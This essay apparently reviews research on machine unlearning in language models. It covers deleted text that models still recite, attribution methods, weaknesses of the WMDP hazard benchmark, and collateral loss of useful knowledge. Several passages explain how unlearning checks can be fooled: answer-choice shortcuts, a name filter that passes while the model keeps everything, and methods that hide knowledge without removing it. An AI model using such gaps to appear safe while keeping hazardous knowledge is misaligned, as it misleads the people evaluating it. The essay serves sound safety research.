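In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a search finds every copy of a text and the model is retrained without them. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text and collected 50-token sequences that each model could finish exactly from the first 25 tokens. The 1.6-billion-weight model could finish about 150,000 such sequences. They then deleted every exact copy of the collected sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch.

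The new models could still complete up to about 40% of the deleted sequences. Many of these sequences came from pages built on a template. One is from a genealogy site's page about where the Irish McSweeney family comes from, and another is from a nearly identical page about the English Ragsdale family. A model can learn the template from pages about other surnames and take "McSweeney" from the prompt.

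For every remaining sequence they examined, the researchers found near-duplicates in the original data that the filter had missed. They then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This lowered the figure to about 1% but removed roughly 31% of the training data. The sequences that still remained were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

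The researchers also showed that exact matching can miss text that was deliberately added to the training data. They trained existing models on altered copies of a recent article, for example with letters randomly switched between upper and lower case. The models learned to complete the original article, even though the new training data contained no long run of its tokens.

Liu and colleagues had produced the model that the formal definition of unlearning treats as ideal, and it could still recite some of the deleted text. Deleting every matching document may therefore not be enough to stop an output. The models were small and the leftover sequences mostly dull, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could reconstruct a whole novel this way. A more plausible case is a famous lyric with thousands of slightly different copies online, because a search that misses a few of them could leave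 enough for the model to learn it.

### Which documents teach a model a fact?

A fact has no fixed wording, so a search has to use a looser criterion, such as whether a document mentions both Paris and France. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search on facts that two OLMo 2 models had learned during one stretch of training. They went back to the start of that stretch, early in training, replaced the matching documents in its data, and repeated it.

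Replacing every document that mentioned both names made the models less likely to learn the fact, but they still scored 31 to 67 points higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned *either* name, which was 17–44% of the documents. Some of what remained after the narrower replacement may have come from earlier training, which the researchers did not change. But a company in the same position would have to choose between a search that misses much of the support for a fact and one that includes a large part of the data.

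Keyword search did better than chance but missed a lot of the relevant text. Replacing the documents ranked highly by BM25, a keyword search method, cut the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 84.8% to 46.8% on multiple-choice questions it had just learned from the MMLU exam set. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 26.9%. A neural search method that compares meanings found even less of the text than BM25.

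### Tracing an output by its influence

Attribution methods try to get around the problem of matching words by asking which training examples affected an output. The direct way to find out is to remove one example, train the model again and see what changes, which is far too expensive to repeat for billions of examples. Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model:

```
influence of z on q  =  ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)
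```

z is a training example, q is the output someone wants to explain, and L is the model's prediction error. ∇L(z) describes how a small change in each weight would affect the error on z, and ∇L(q) does the same for q. If the changes that help the model predict z also help it predict q, the score is high. H describes how the error curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ adjusts the score for that. Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

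The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which rarely happens with language models. And it evaluates one example at a time. If a thousand pages contain the same chorus, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though the model learned the chorus from those pages.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the highest-scoring texts are the right ones. They trained small models with and without the sentences related to certain facts, and kept only the facts that a model learned with those sentences but not without them. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences named both parts of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. The share was at most 35% for one model and 26% for another, which was trained on Wikipedia. With one method on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only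 one of the two names.

Those single-name sentences may not be mistakes, because Nadkarni and colleagues also had to replace documents that contained only one of the names before the models stopped learning the facts. But they make a poor forget set, because a sentence that mentions only Warsaw may support hundreds of other facts about the city. The models here were small, and results on larger ones are mixed too. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

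*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the documents behind a fact are harder to trace when many of them state it. The researchers taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents contained each one. When a single document stated a fact, a method called TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated it in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Documents that resembled the question but were about something else reduced TRAK's success to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

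Much of the problem came from averaging over a whole document when only a few tokens carry the fact. The usual error measure also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, which are often the ones that matter. Changing that measure and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 points, depending on the method. The new measure also helped on an existing set of real-world facts. When the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the new measure.

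For most of what a model writes, there is no known correct list of source examples to check a search against. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that a generated text can mix facts, style and structure that match no single training example. Different attribution methods can also give different results for the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, which matters if a court or a royalty scheme relies on the result.

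Simpler tools already work at full scale. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's outputs to exact matches among trillions of training tokens. These matches show where the words appear, but they don't show what caused the output. They are also easily lost. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace struggles to find the source of longer pieces of code when variables are renamed.

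Unlearning researchers have started to use influence scores, but mostly after someone else has chosen the texts to forget. *RapidUn* (2025) uses the scores to weight each example in a small forget set, but acknowledges that the set may not cover all the unwanted behaviour. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trains a model until its outputs no longer appear to depend on a given forget set. Jha and colleagues think influence estimates could help to choose the forget set itself, but they call doing this across trillions of tokens an open challenge. The search would also have to start from an unwanted output, so a safety team could use it only for hazards the team had already thought to ask the model about.

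## Do stand-in questions measure the knowledge people want removed?

A company can check whether a song was removed by looking for its lyrics in the model's output, but a safety team can't publish the knowledge it most wants removed. It has to test with stand-in questions, usually the WMDP questions that experts wrote from threat models. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. Some later work is less cautious, such as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), which describes WMDP accuracy as reflecting whether a model "has truly forgotten the sensitive knowledge".

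### From wrong answers to missing knowledge

The detective novel from earlier shows how much this reasoning assumes. The publisher wants the solution gone and tests the model with public questions about the plot, such as who had a key to the library. Suppose the treated model gets them wrong. To conclude that it can't give away the ending, the publisher has to believe that

1. the model got the questions wrong because it no longer knows the answers,
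2. it has also lost the rest of the plot, which the questions only sample,
3. a model that has lost the plot doesn't know the solution either,
4. a model that doesn't know the solution can't help a reader work it out.

WMDP can't test the fourth assumption. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their questions measure only whether a model retains knowledge, and that some hazards may appear only in longer, more realistic tests. A model that reasons well might work out the solution from clues in the reader's questions, so the assumption probably gets weaker as models improve. The evidence on the other three assumptions is mixed.

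### The check against withheld questions

While building WMDP, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They tested Zephyr-7B on these questions before and after applying RMU. Both times, the model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, and its accuracy on both sets fell after RMU. They conclude that WMDP is a "reasonable proxy" for especially hazardous knowledge.

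This is useful but limited evidence for the third assumption. The check covers one subject, one small model and one unlearning method. With only 122 questions, chance could shift a score by about eight points in either direction, so the check could have missed a real difference.

RMU is also an awkward method for this check because it removes so much, including most of Zephyr's introductory virology. A method that damages everything resembling virology will lower both scores, even if the public questions are a poor guide to the withheld ones. The result would be stronger evidence if the method had removed only a narrow area of knowledge and the score on the withheld questions had still fallen.

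Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues cite this check as showing that models with lower WMDP scores are "less capable for malicious use". That goes too far, because the check only compared two sets of multiple-choice questions and didn't test what anyone could do with the model.

### Answering without seeing the question

Multiple-choice questions can also contain clues to the answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for such clues in WMDP's 1,273 biology questions because they needed a reliable test for models they had trained on filtered data. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, whereas random guessing would score 25%.

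Three language models then received the four answers to each question but not the question itself. They scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three chose the right answer for 405 questions, or 31.8% of the set. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

O'Brien and colleagues call these 405 "shortcut" questions and replaced the full set with two others:

- A "robust" set contains the remaining 868 questions in their original form.
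- A "cloze" set contains 1,076 questions without the list of choices. The researchers measure how probable the model finds each of the four answers separately, adjust for length, and take the most probable as its choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "both A and C" as an option.

The table shows how the choice of questions affects the scores of two of their models. They trained one on ordinary data and the other on data from which the weaker of their two filters had removed much of the relevant biology.

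| Questions | Ordinary model | Filtered model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% | 11.6 |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.3% | 56.8% | 16.5 |
| 868 robust questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 9.3 |

The filtered model seems to retain a fair amount of knowledge when tested on the full set, but it scores much closer to chance on the robust set. On the cloze set, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The full set alone would therefore understate the filter's effect.

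The two models differ most on the shortcut questions, possibly because some of those questions require knowledge of biology after all. Suppose the four answers to a question about Harry Potter are complete statements, and only one, "Hedwig is Harry's owl", is true. Anyone who knows the books can choose it without seeing the question. Some of the 405 shortcut questions may be like this, so the label "shortcut" probably covers both questions with a giveaway and questions that a model can answer only by knowing the subject.

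Shortcuts mostly make high scores less informative, since a model can score well without the knowledge. In unlearning, they can also make a drop in score misleading, because a method might make the model worse at spotting the likely answer without removing the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their own models. The filtered model might have done badly only because its training data contained fewer multiple-choice questions, so they trained both models on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions. Both improved by only about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them remained. This supports their view that the filtered model lacked knowledge of the material.

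The question format also affected which safeguard looked better. Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on forget texts, did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze questions.

### Wrong answers from a confused model

A model can also fail a question it knows the answer to. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) took ordinary exam questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong answer in each with a term that appears often in WMDP's forget texts. The new option was usually irrelevant, so the questions should have become slightly easier, and for the original Zephyr model they generally did. But the accuracy of the version treated with RMU fell by about 28 points, to nearly the level of guessing.

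The treated model still had the answers to these questions, since it could choose them before the change. It apparently reacted to a single term. WMDP questions are full of such terms, so the model may get them wrong for the same reason, whether or not it still has the knowledge. The first assumption on the publisher's list is therefore unsafe for RMU.

Li and colleagues looked for knowledge that RMU might have left behind. They trained a simple classifier on half of the questions to pick the right answer from the model's internal activity, then tested it on the other half. It did only slightly better than chance, which is some evidence that RMU removed the knowledge. Still, they note that RMU changes only three of the model's layers and "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

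Thaker and colleagues also tested pairs of questions from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Each pair asked about one author the model should have forgotten and one it should still know. A model trained to decline questions about the first author often declined the whole prompt, although it could answer the second question when that question was asked alone. Gradient ascent, which looked weaker on the standard test, gave much the same answers whether the questions were asked together or separately.

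The same group has since expanded these experiments into a larger benchmark, *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), which extends the paired questions to four existing benchmarks. One pair combines a question about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised with one about the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, which is from a different series. The group also rewrote WMDP's biology and chemistry questions so that the model has to answer in its own words, and dropped any that depend on the answer choices. Existing methods did much worse on BLUR than on the original tests, and simple methods like gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones. If the original benchmarks had measured removal well, the newer methods should have kept more of their lead on BLUR.

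### Do the questions match the material?

Another problem with the cybersecurity questions is that the texts researchers use for removal seem to contain few of the answers. *SHRED* reports a search of WMDP's forget texts for distinctive words from each correct answer. The search found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

Many of those matches were coincidences. The researchers read the first five for cybersecurity and found only one where the text would help answer the question. In another, the shared word was "special", which the text contained only as part of "specially". They estimate that the forget texts teach the material for 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five examples are far too few for a reliable estimate (and a fifth of 46.1% is closer to 9%), but the real figure is probably well below 46%.

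RMU nevertheless brings the cybersecurity score close to guessing. Li and colleagues might see this as a success, since they wanted methods that remove a whole field from a limited sample. *SHRED* attributes the low score to RMU disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole field, including questions that the forget texts never covered. The score can't distinguish removal from disruption, because both would produce wrong answers. The *SHRED* researchers have some stake in this, as their own method lowered the cybersecurity score by only three to five points and they treat WMDP as outside their method's intended use. They still think the benchmark is useful for measuring whether a model has ability in a hazardous field.

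Some of the questions may not be about hazards at all. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people read 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 of them didn't test dangerous knowledge. A perfectly precise method would leave the model able to answer those 20. The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, started with an accuracy of 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and could only guess on the other 108, it would score

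```
(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 0.30
```

If the model could answer all 20 harmless questions, it would score 37%, the same as the paper's own method. So the usual goal of 25% is too low for this set, and a method that reaches it has probably removed something it should have kept. The exact figure depends on one group's judgement of what is dangerous, which other experts might dispute.

### Fitting the proxy instead of the target

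So far, the problems come from the questions. Another arises when researchers develop a method using the same material they later test it on.

Thaker and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately silly solution to TOFU, a filter that replaces the answer with a refusal whenever the question or answer contains the full name of an author on the removal list. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the questions about those authors and none of the questions about the others. It is almost perfect by these measures, yet the model behind it is unchanged and retains everything it learned about every author. The filter works because each question and answer in TOFU includes an author's full name, which real conversations often don't.

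They found an accidental version of the same thing in ECO, a 2024 method that uses a classifier to recognise questions on forbidden subjects and then distorts those questions. Its first version was reported to have the best results yet on WMDP. But the test software names the subject in a line before each question, and the ordinary MMLU questions used for comparison had subject names like "college biology". ECO's classifier had learned to look for the word "college". With that line removed, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than a coin toss.

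A method can also fit the proxy by training on it directly. *EvoMU* (2026) uses the WMDP biology questions as the forget set and measures forgetting by the drop in accuracy on those questions. In the detective novel example, this would mean training the model to fail the question about the library key and then asking it who had the key. A good result would show that the training had worked on that question, but it would be very little evidence about whether the model still knew who the murderer was.

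Zhang's thesis, *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, illustrates why that test is too easy. Zhang tried to make models forget a skill by training them on random answers, and the models then gave nearly random answers on the examples from that training. A test made from those examples would suggest the skill was gone even if the models could still do everything else it involves.

Holding back some of the questions helps only partly. If researchers train on 80% of WMDP and test on the rest, as one project described earlier did, a good score shows that the method hasn't just learned to fail particular questions. It can't show that the method removes knowledge of hazards that WMDP's experts left out, since those are missing from both parts. Li and colleagues' biology test has a milder form of this problem, because they trained RMU on the papers that the questions came from. O'Brien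 and colleagues' test has a similar problem, because they built the keyword list for their data filter from WMDP's biology forget texts and then measured the result with versions of WMDP's biology questions.

Using completely unrelated material isn't easy either. When Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier on WMDP's forget texts, it recognised WMDP's questions no better than chance, probably because scraped articles look very different from multiple-choice questions. It worked only after they trained it on half of the questions. Researchers who want good results on the benchmark therefore have a strong incentive to look at the questions.

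Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks withhold some questions and write them in formats that developers haven't seen. They also want papers to state whom a method is meant to protect against. The methods failed even in their tests, which assumed only ordinary users asking ordinary questions.

### When the right knowledge stays in the model

Researchers have often judged knowledge removed when it was still present, a problem that Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* described again in November 2026. In these cases the target was right but the method failed to remove it, so a better list of targets wouldn't have helped.

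Tests can also wrongly show that knowledge has survived. Feng, Xu and colleagues report in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests introduce so much new information that they may teach the model the material again. They also found that results vary greatly from one task to another, so a good or bad result on a single task is weak evidence of whether removal worked.

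### The case for an imperfect public test

Defenders of WMDP can accept most of these criticisms and still think the field is better off with it. Developers' own tests were private, whereas anyone can run WMDP automatically and compare the results with other people's.

The WMDP questions, whatever their flaws, were useful straight away. Li and colleagues used them to test three earlier unlearning methods on Zephyr and found that none worked. One, LLMU, did a lot of damage while removing very little. It lowered the biology score only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while general accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.1% to 44.7% and the score on a ten-point conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

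Publishing the full set of questions also made the criticism possible, because it let O'Brien and colleagues count the shortcut questions and let *SHRED* compare answers with forget texts. A company's private test may have the same faults, but nobody outside the company can check it this way.

Li and colleagues were more cautious about WMDP than some of the people who use it. They warned that relying on it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". They suggested using it as a first screen, after which biosecurity experts would test high-scoring models more fully. The shortcut questions matter less in such a screen because they mostly raise scores, which would lead to unnecessary checks more often than missed ones.

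The defence is weaker when researchers ignore the warnings. Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used the standard design, with one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. TOFU and WMDP alone accounted for 31% of the papers, and some papers tested their methods only on WMDP. Improved questions have been available since 2025, but they haven't replaced the originals. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still measures the removal of hazardous knowledge by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP. It also combines the biology and cybersecurity scores into a single number, as if both sets measured forgetting equally well, although the forget texts seem to match the biology questions much better than the cybersecurity ones.

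## What useful knowledge is lost when the target is drawn too wide?

When models unlearned a batch of songs, they also lost many songs outside it. In biology and computer security, unlearning may accidentally remove knowledge that doctors or security engineers rely on.

### Why neighbouring knowledge goes too

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives an example with harmless facts. When the researchers made a model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris", it also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely in several ways, including removing the fact itself and removing part of what "capital" means to the model, which damages its knowledge of every other capital.

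*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses this effect in models simple enough for exact mathematics. Take a linear model, which predicts w·x for an example x, and apply one step of gradient ascent to an example it should forget:

```
w_new = w + 2η · (w·x_f − y) · x_f
change in the prediction for x_q = 2η · (w·x_f − y) · (x_f · x_q)
```

w stands for the weights, x_f for the example to forget, y for its correct answer, x_q for an example to keep, and η for the size of the step. The last factor, x_f · x_q, is large when the two examples have similar features and zero when they have nothing in common. The damage therefore falls mostly on the neighbours of the forgotten example. *What Should LLMs Forget* reports the same pattern in a language model, where the texts closest to the forget set in the model's internal representation got worse the most.

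Hazardous and beneficial work have much in common. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) points out that a security engineer checking a patch uses much the same vocabulary and reasoning as an attacker, and that vaccine research similarly overlaps with hazardous virology. A model's early and middle layers process both kinds of request alike, and the processing diverges mainly in later layers. Models also store more concepts than they have dimensions, so changing a weight to remove one concept can disturb others.

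Harmful and beneficial uses sometimes depend on the same fact. Hu and colleagues ask how a model that has unlearned biological weapons should respond when asked whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is both a medicine and a toxin that biosecurity experts worry about, so the question could reasonably go in either the forget set or the retain set.

### What RMU removed, subject by subject

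The WMDP paper shows how uneven the losses can be. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, before and after Li and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three models. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
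| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The models kept most of their knowledge of college biology and computer science, but their scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the targets, fell by 16 to 38 points. Yi, which had scored highest in both of those subjects, also lost the most.

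Zephyr's loss of 26.5 points in virology barely changes its overall MMLU score. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if they all counted equally, the loss would lower the average by less than half a point. A developer who looked only at the average could release the model without noticing that its knowledge of introductory virology was gone.

Li and colleagues also tried RMU on physics, law and economics, which they chose because these fields are fairly separate from the rest of MMLU. Removing physics changed the mathematics scores only slightly. Collateral loss therefore probably depends on both the method and how isolated the field is, and hazardous biology isn't very isolated.

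### Choosing what to protect

The retain set in these experiments was WikiText, which contains little about introductory virology. More text of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. *RA²* (2026) cut a WikiText retain set from 500 examples to 25, repeating the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, at 56.6% with the full set and 56.0% with the smallest. The score on one measure of knowledge close to the target varied between 42% and 52% as the set shrank, and was lowest with all 500 examples.

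Which texts go into the retain set seems to matter more than how many. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compares small retain sets made of the examples most typical of everything the model should keep with ones made of the examples closest in meaning to the forget set. Typical examples can protect general usefulness, but they don't necessarily help a method separate the target from its neighbours. In the Paris example, a sentence about Madrid would protect the model's knowledge of Spain's capital better than an article about football would.

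*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) found that relying on any single set of neighbours gave worse results than a varied mixture. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* notes that storage, privacy or lack of access often rules out a complete retain set, so it combines neighbouring texts, such as harmless academic papers for WMDP, with general knowledge. Identifying the neighbours still takes nearly as much expertise as deciding what is hazardous.

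Protecting knowledge similar to the target can also leave more of the target in place. Li and colleagues avoided similar texts partly for this reason. Ronchetti's method records a model's internal activity on harmless questions that resemble the hazardous ones, then blocks weight changes that would affect that activity. One version kept accuracy on the matched harmless questions at 99.6% or higher, but it lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy only from 41.1% to 39.1% on one model and from 38.4% to 31.5% on another. A different version did better on Qwen3.5-4B, reducing the share of hazardous requests the model complied with from 22.5% to 3.9% with no loss on the matched questions. How well the two kinds of knowledge can be separated seems to vary with the model and the method.

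### How far the damage spreads

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested how damage fades with distance from the unlearned text. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After each unlearning run, they measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With gradient ascent on a Llama model, perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its original level on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same subject, and 2.4 times on passages about different subjects.

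The researchers express this leakage as a ratio:

```
ρ = log(perplexity after / before, on the text to keep) / log(perplexity after / before, on the forget set)
```

A value of 0 means that the text to keep was unharmed, and 1 means that it was harmed as much as the target. The averages above give values of roughly 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for different ones. These figures are high partly because gradient ascent had no retain set to limit the damage. The two gentler methods had much smaller effects, even on the forget set, but the damage still usually followed the same order. On a multiple-choice test, the Llama model treated with gradient ascent lost 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on different subjects.

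Su and colleagues could also predict much of the leakage before changing the model, mainly by comparing the forget set with the texts to keep. For gradient ascent on Llama, their best predictor explained about 71% of the variation in ρ on a subject that was not in its training data. A company could use such predictions to spot a risky forget set, but they would cover only the subjects it thinks to check.

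Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, made the boundary much finer by testing harmful and harmless uses of the same concept. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, such as encryption and social media. They trained models on both halves of every pair, then tried to remove the harmful half. Their main score subtracts the average harmfulness of a model's answers from their average helpfulness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For one Llama model:

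```
Trained only on the harmless half:   0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62
RMU:                                 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31
Gradient ascent:                     0.22 − 0.08 = 0.14
```

Gradient ascent made the model fairly safe by making it nearly useless. RMU kept more of the model's helpfulness but removed less of the harm. Every method had a retain set with a harmless counterpart for each harmful text. Developers usually won't have a retain set matched this well, and even one that is doesn't guarantee a clean separation of harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. Training a model to refuse the harmful requests scored 0.43, better than any unlearning method, but this didn't test whether the model could still answer them.

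The benchmark has some weaknesses. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a method could separate them by style. Kale and Harris didn't tune the unlearning methods, which may have hurt their performance, and they excluded the most severe hazards. The results also did not transfer well between models. "Automation" was among the three easiest concepts to separate for three of the four methods on a small Qwen model, but among the three hardest for all four on Llama.

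### Searching for losses that standard tests miss

A fixed test detects only the losses its writers thought to check for. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for losses that such tests miss. They define a "knowledge hole" as a sensible question that the original model answers well, but the treated model answers badly, and that can't be answered from the forget set.

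They generated two sets of questions for the version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU:

- For "adjacent" knowledge, a language model took five keywords from each of 200 forget texts and wrote a harmless question about each keyword. This made 1,000 questions, of which 105 passed the final filter.
- For "latent" knowledge, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write questions that the treated model would answer badly. A judge model gave the highest reward for a valid question that drew gibberish, and the training also rewarded variety. After filtering and removing near-repeats, 75 questions remained.

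The judge then marked the answers from 1 to 10. The original model never got a 1 on either set. The treated model got a 1 on 45.7% of the adjacent questions and 98.7% of the latent ones, although its MMLU score had fallen by only about one point. For example, it couldn't coherently answer a question about how virology relates to other sciences, such as medicine and biochemistry.

The 98.7% shows that a search can find questions that the treated model answers with gibberish. It isn't the share of ordinary questions that the model would fail, because the researchers selected these questions for their gibberish answers. The 45.7% is more informative about nearby knowledge because the adjacent questions were written without reference to the treated model's answers. The researchers found similar problems with three other methods, which they used to remove 50 harmful examples about subjects such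 as drugs and weapons. With those methods, between 32% and 75% of the answers to adjacent questions received the lowest mark.

The filter also hides some of the loss. It discarded nearly 90% of the adjacent questions for RMU. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of harmless text in the biology papers used as the forget set. If one of those papers explains something harmless, the definition treats losing that explanation as intended, so a loss caused by a badly chosen forget set would not count as a knowledge hole.

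The obvious remedy is to add the failed questions to the retain set and start again, which Ko and colleagues did three times with LLMU. The share of adjacent answers with the lowest mark fell from 38.5% to 8.1% in the first round, rose to 65.2% in the second, and fell to 27.6% in the third. Each time, a new search found many more questions that the model failed. This may be partly because they kept the retain set at 817 examples, so adding the new questions meant dropping most of the old ones.

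*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of the same problem in models that also take images, though its tests mostly cover text. The researchers suggest that unlearning pictures of weapons might make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment, but they leave this for later work.

### Is a wide target worth the cost?

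The argument for a wide target is that removing too little could do far more harm than removing too much. A missed hazard could contribute to a pandemic, whereas a student who gets no answer about virology can open a textbook. Li and colleagues reason somewhat like this about "Viral Vector Research", one of their biology headings. They accept that the field has major benefits for treatments such as gene therapy, but include it because they think wide public access to the information has little value and could do harm.

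The opposing argument is that people who prevent and treat harm lose the most. Li and colleagues themselves warn that removing dual-use knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, may hurt defenders as much as attackers. A model can also need the knowledge to behave safely itself. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them in new settings. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* questions whether a topic such as synthetic biology can be singled out for removal at all, which both sides tend to assume.

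The unequal harms of removing too much and too little justify a wider target only if the extra width removes extra danger. Sometimes it does. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* compares forget sets of equal size, with and without the facts that support the target. Under gradient ascent, including the supporting facts raised the score for forgetting from 0.871 to 0.926 but lowered the score for keeping other knowledge from 0.857 to 0.745. All five methods showed the same trade-off. But RMU's damage to introductory virology is harder to justify this way, since Li and colleagues didn't consider that material hazardous and wanted to keep it.

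Better methods can also remove a given target with less loss of other knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes attempts to keep biology out of a model trained on Wikipedia. A narrow filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. A third approach left the articles in and confined what the model learned from them to designated weights. For the same loss of other knowledge, including knowledge close to biology, it removed more biology than either filter. It has to be part of the original training, so it can't be used on a model that already exists.

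None of these experiments measures how many attacks the removal prevents or how many patients receive worse care because of it. They can show that a method removes useful knowledge unnecessarily, but choosing between a narrow and a wide target still requires a judgement about risk.

### Giving approved users the full model

Li and colleagues would avoid some of this conflict by giving approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, access to the original model under strict rules. A wide target would then do much less harm, because the experts who most need the removed knowledge could still get it.

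They cite a precedent from OpenAI, which had given selected testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails for work on biological misuse. That was a small testing arrangement, and it loosened a model's restrictions rather than restoring removed knowledge. In 2025, Barez and colleagues still described context-dependent access as a challenge for unlearning.

The proposal requires developers to verify who their customers are and what they intend, which banks call "know your customer". A virologist at a large institute should be easy to approve, but a student, a doctor at a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains free software may have an equally good reason to ask and much less evidence to prove it. Anyone refused would be left with the unlearned model, so its collateral losses would still matter. The full model would also still exist, and its safety would depend on how well the developer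 controlled access.

Two-tier access can't protect a model whose complete weights are public, since anyone can run it. A developer could publish only the unlearned weights and keep the original private, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that people who have the unlearned weights may be able to restore what was removed.

### Harm from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues raise a deeper objection to drawing any boundary around topics. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which come from combining knowledge across fields. A harmful capability could therefore emerge from pieces of knowledge that are each harmless. For example, a model might use basic programming concepts to work out a security technique that had been removed. If so, deleting every hazardous topic could still leave the model dangerous, and deleting the harmless knowledge as well would make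 the model far less useful to everyone.

Barez and colleagues argue that a model could rebuild a removed capability from the knowledge it keeps. Their logic is sound, and experiments with harmless facts support it. A model that knows who Ben's mother and sister are can infer who his sister's mother is. GPT-3.5 identified a hidden city from a set of distances, none of which was enough on its own. But Barez and colleagues argue from general principles and don't measure how often a model can rebuild a hazardous capability after unlearning.

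The objection probably applies more to some fields than others. A model that has lost Susan's phone number can't work it out by reasoning, and much of experimental biology is similar, because people had to run experiments to learn the facts. Cybersecurity depends more on reasoning about code. Many of WMDP's cybersecurity questions test that skill, and a model that can reason well about code for a programmer can also do so for an attacker. OpenAI's Astra model can find software flaws that nobody had recorded.

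Removal can still be useful. To block an inference, a developer has to break each route to it, but doesn't have to delete every fact along the way, and can try to break the route at a point that few legitimate users depend on. An attacker who has to lead a model through a long chain of reasoning may also fail where a direct question would have worked. Both advantages shrink as models get better at reasoning, because they will find more routes and need less guidance.

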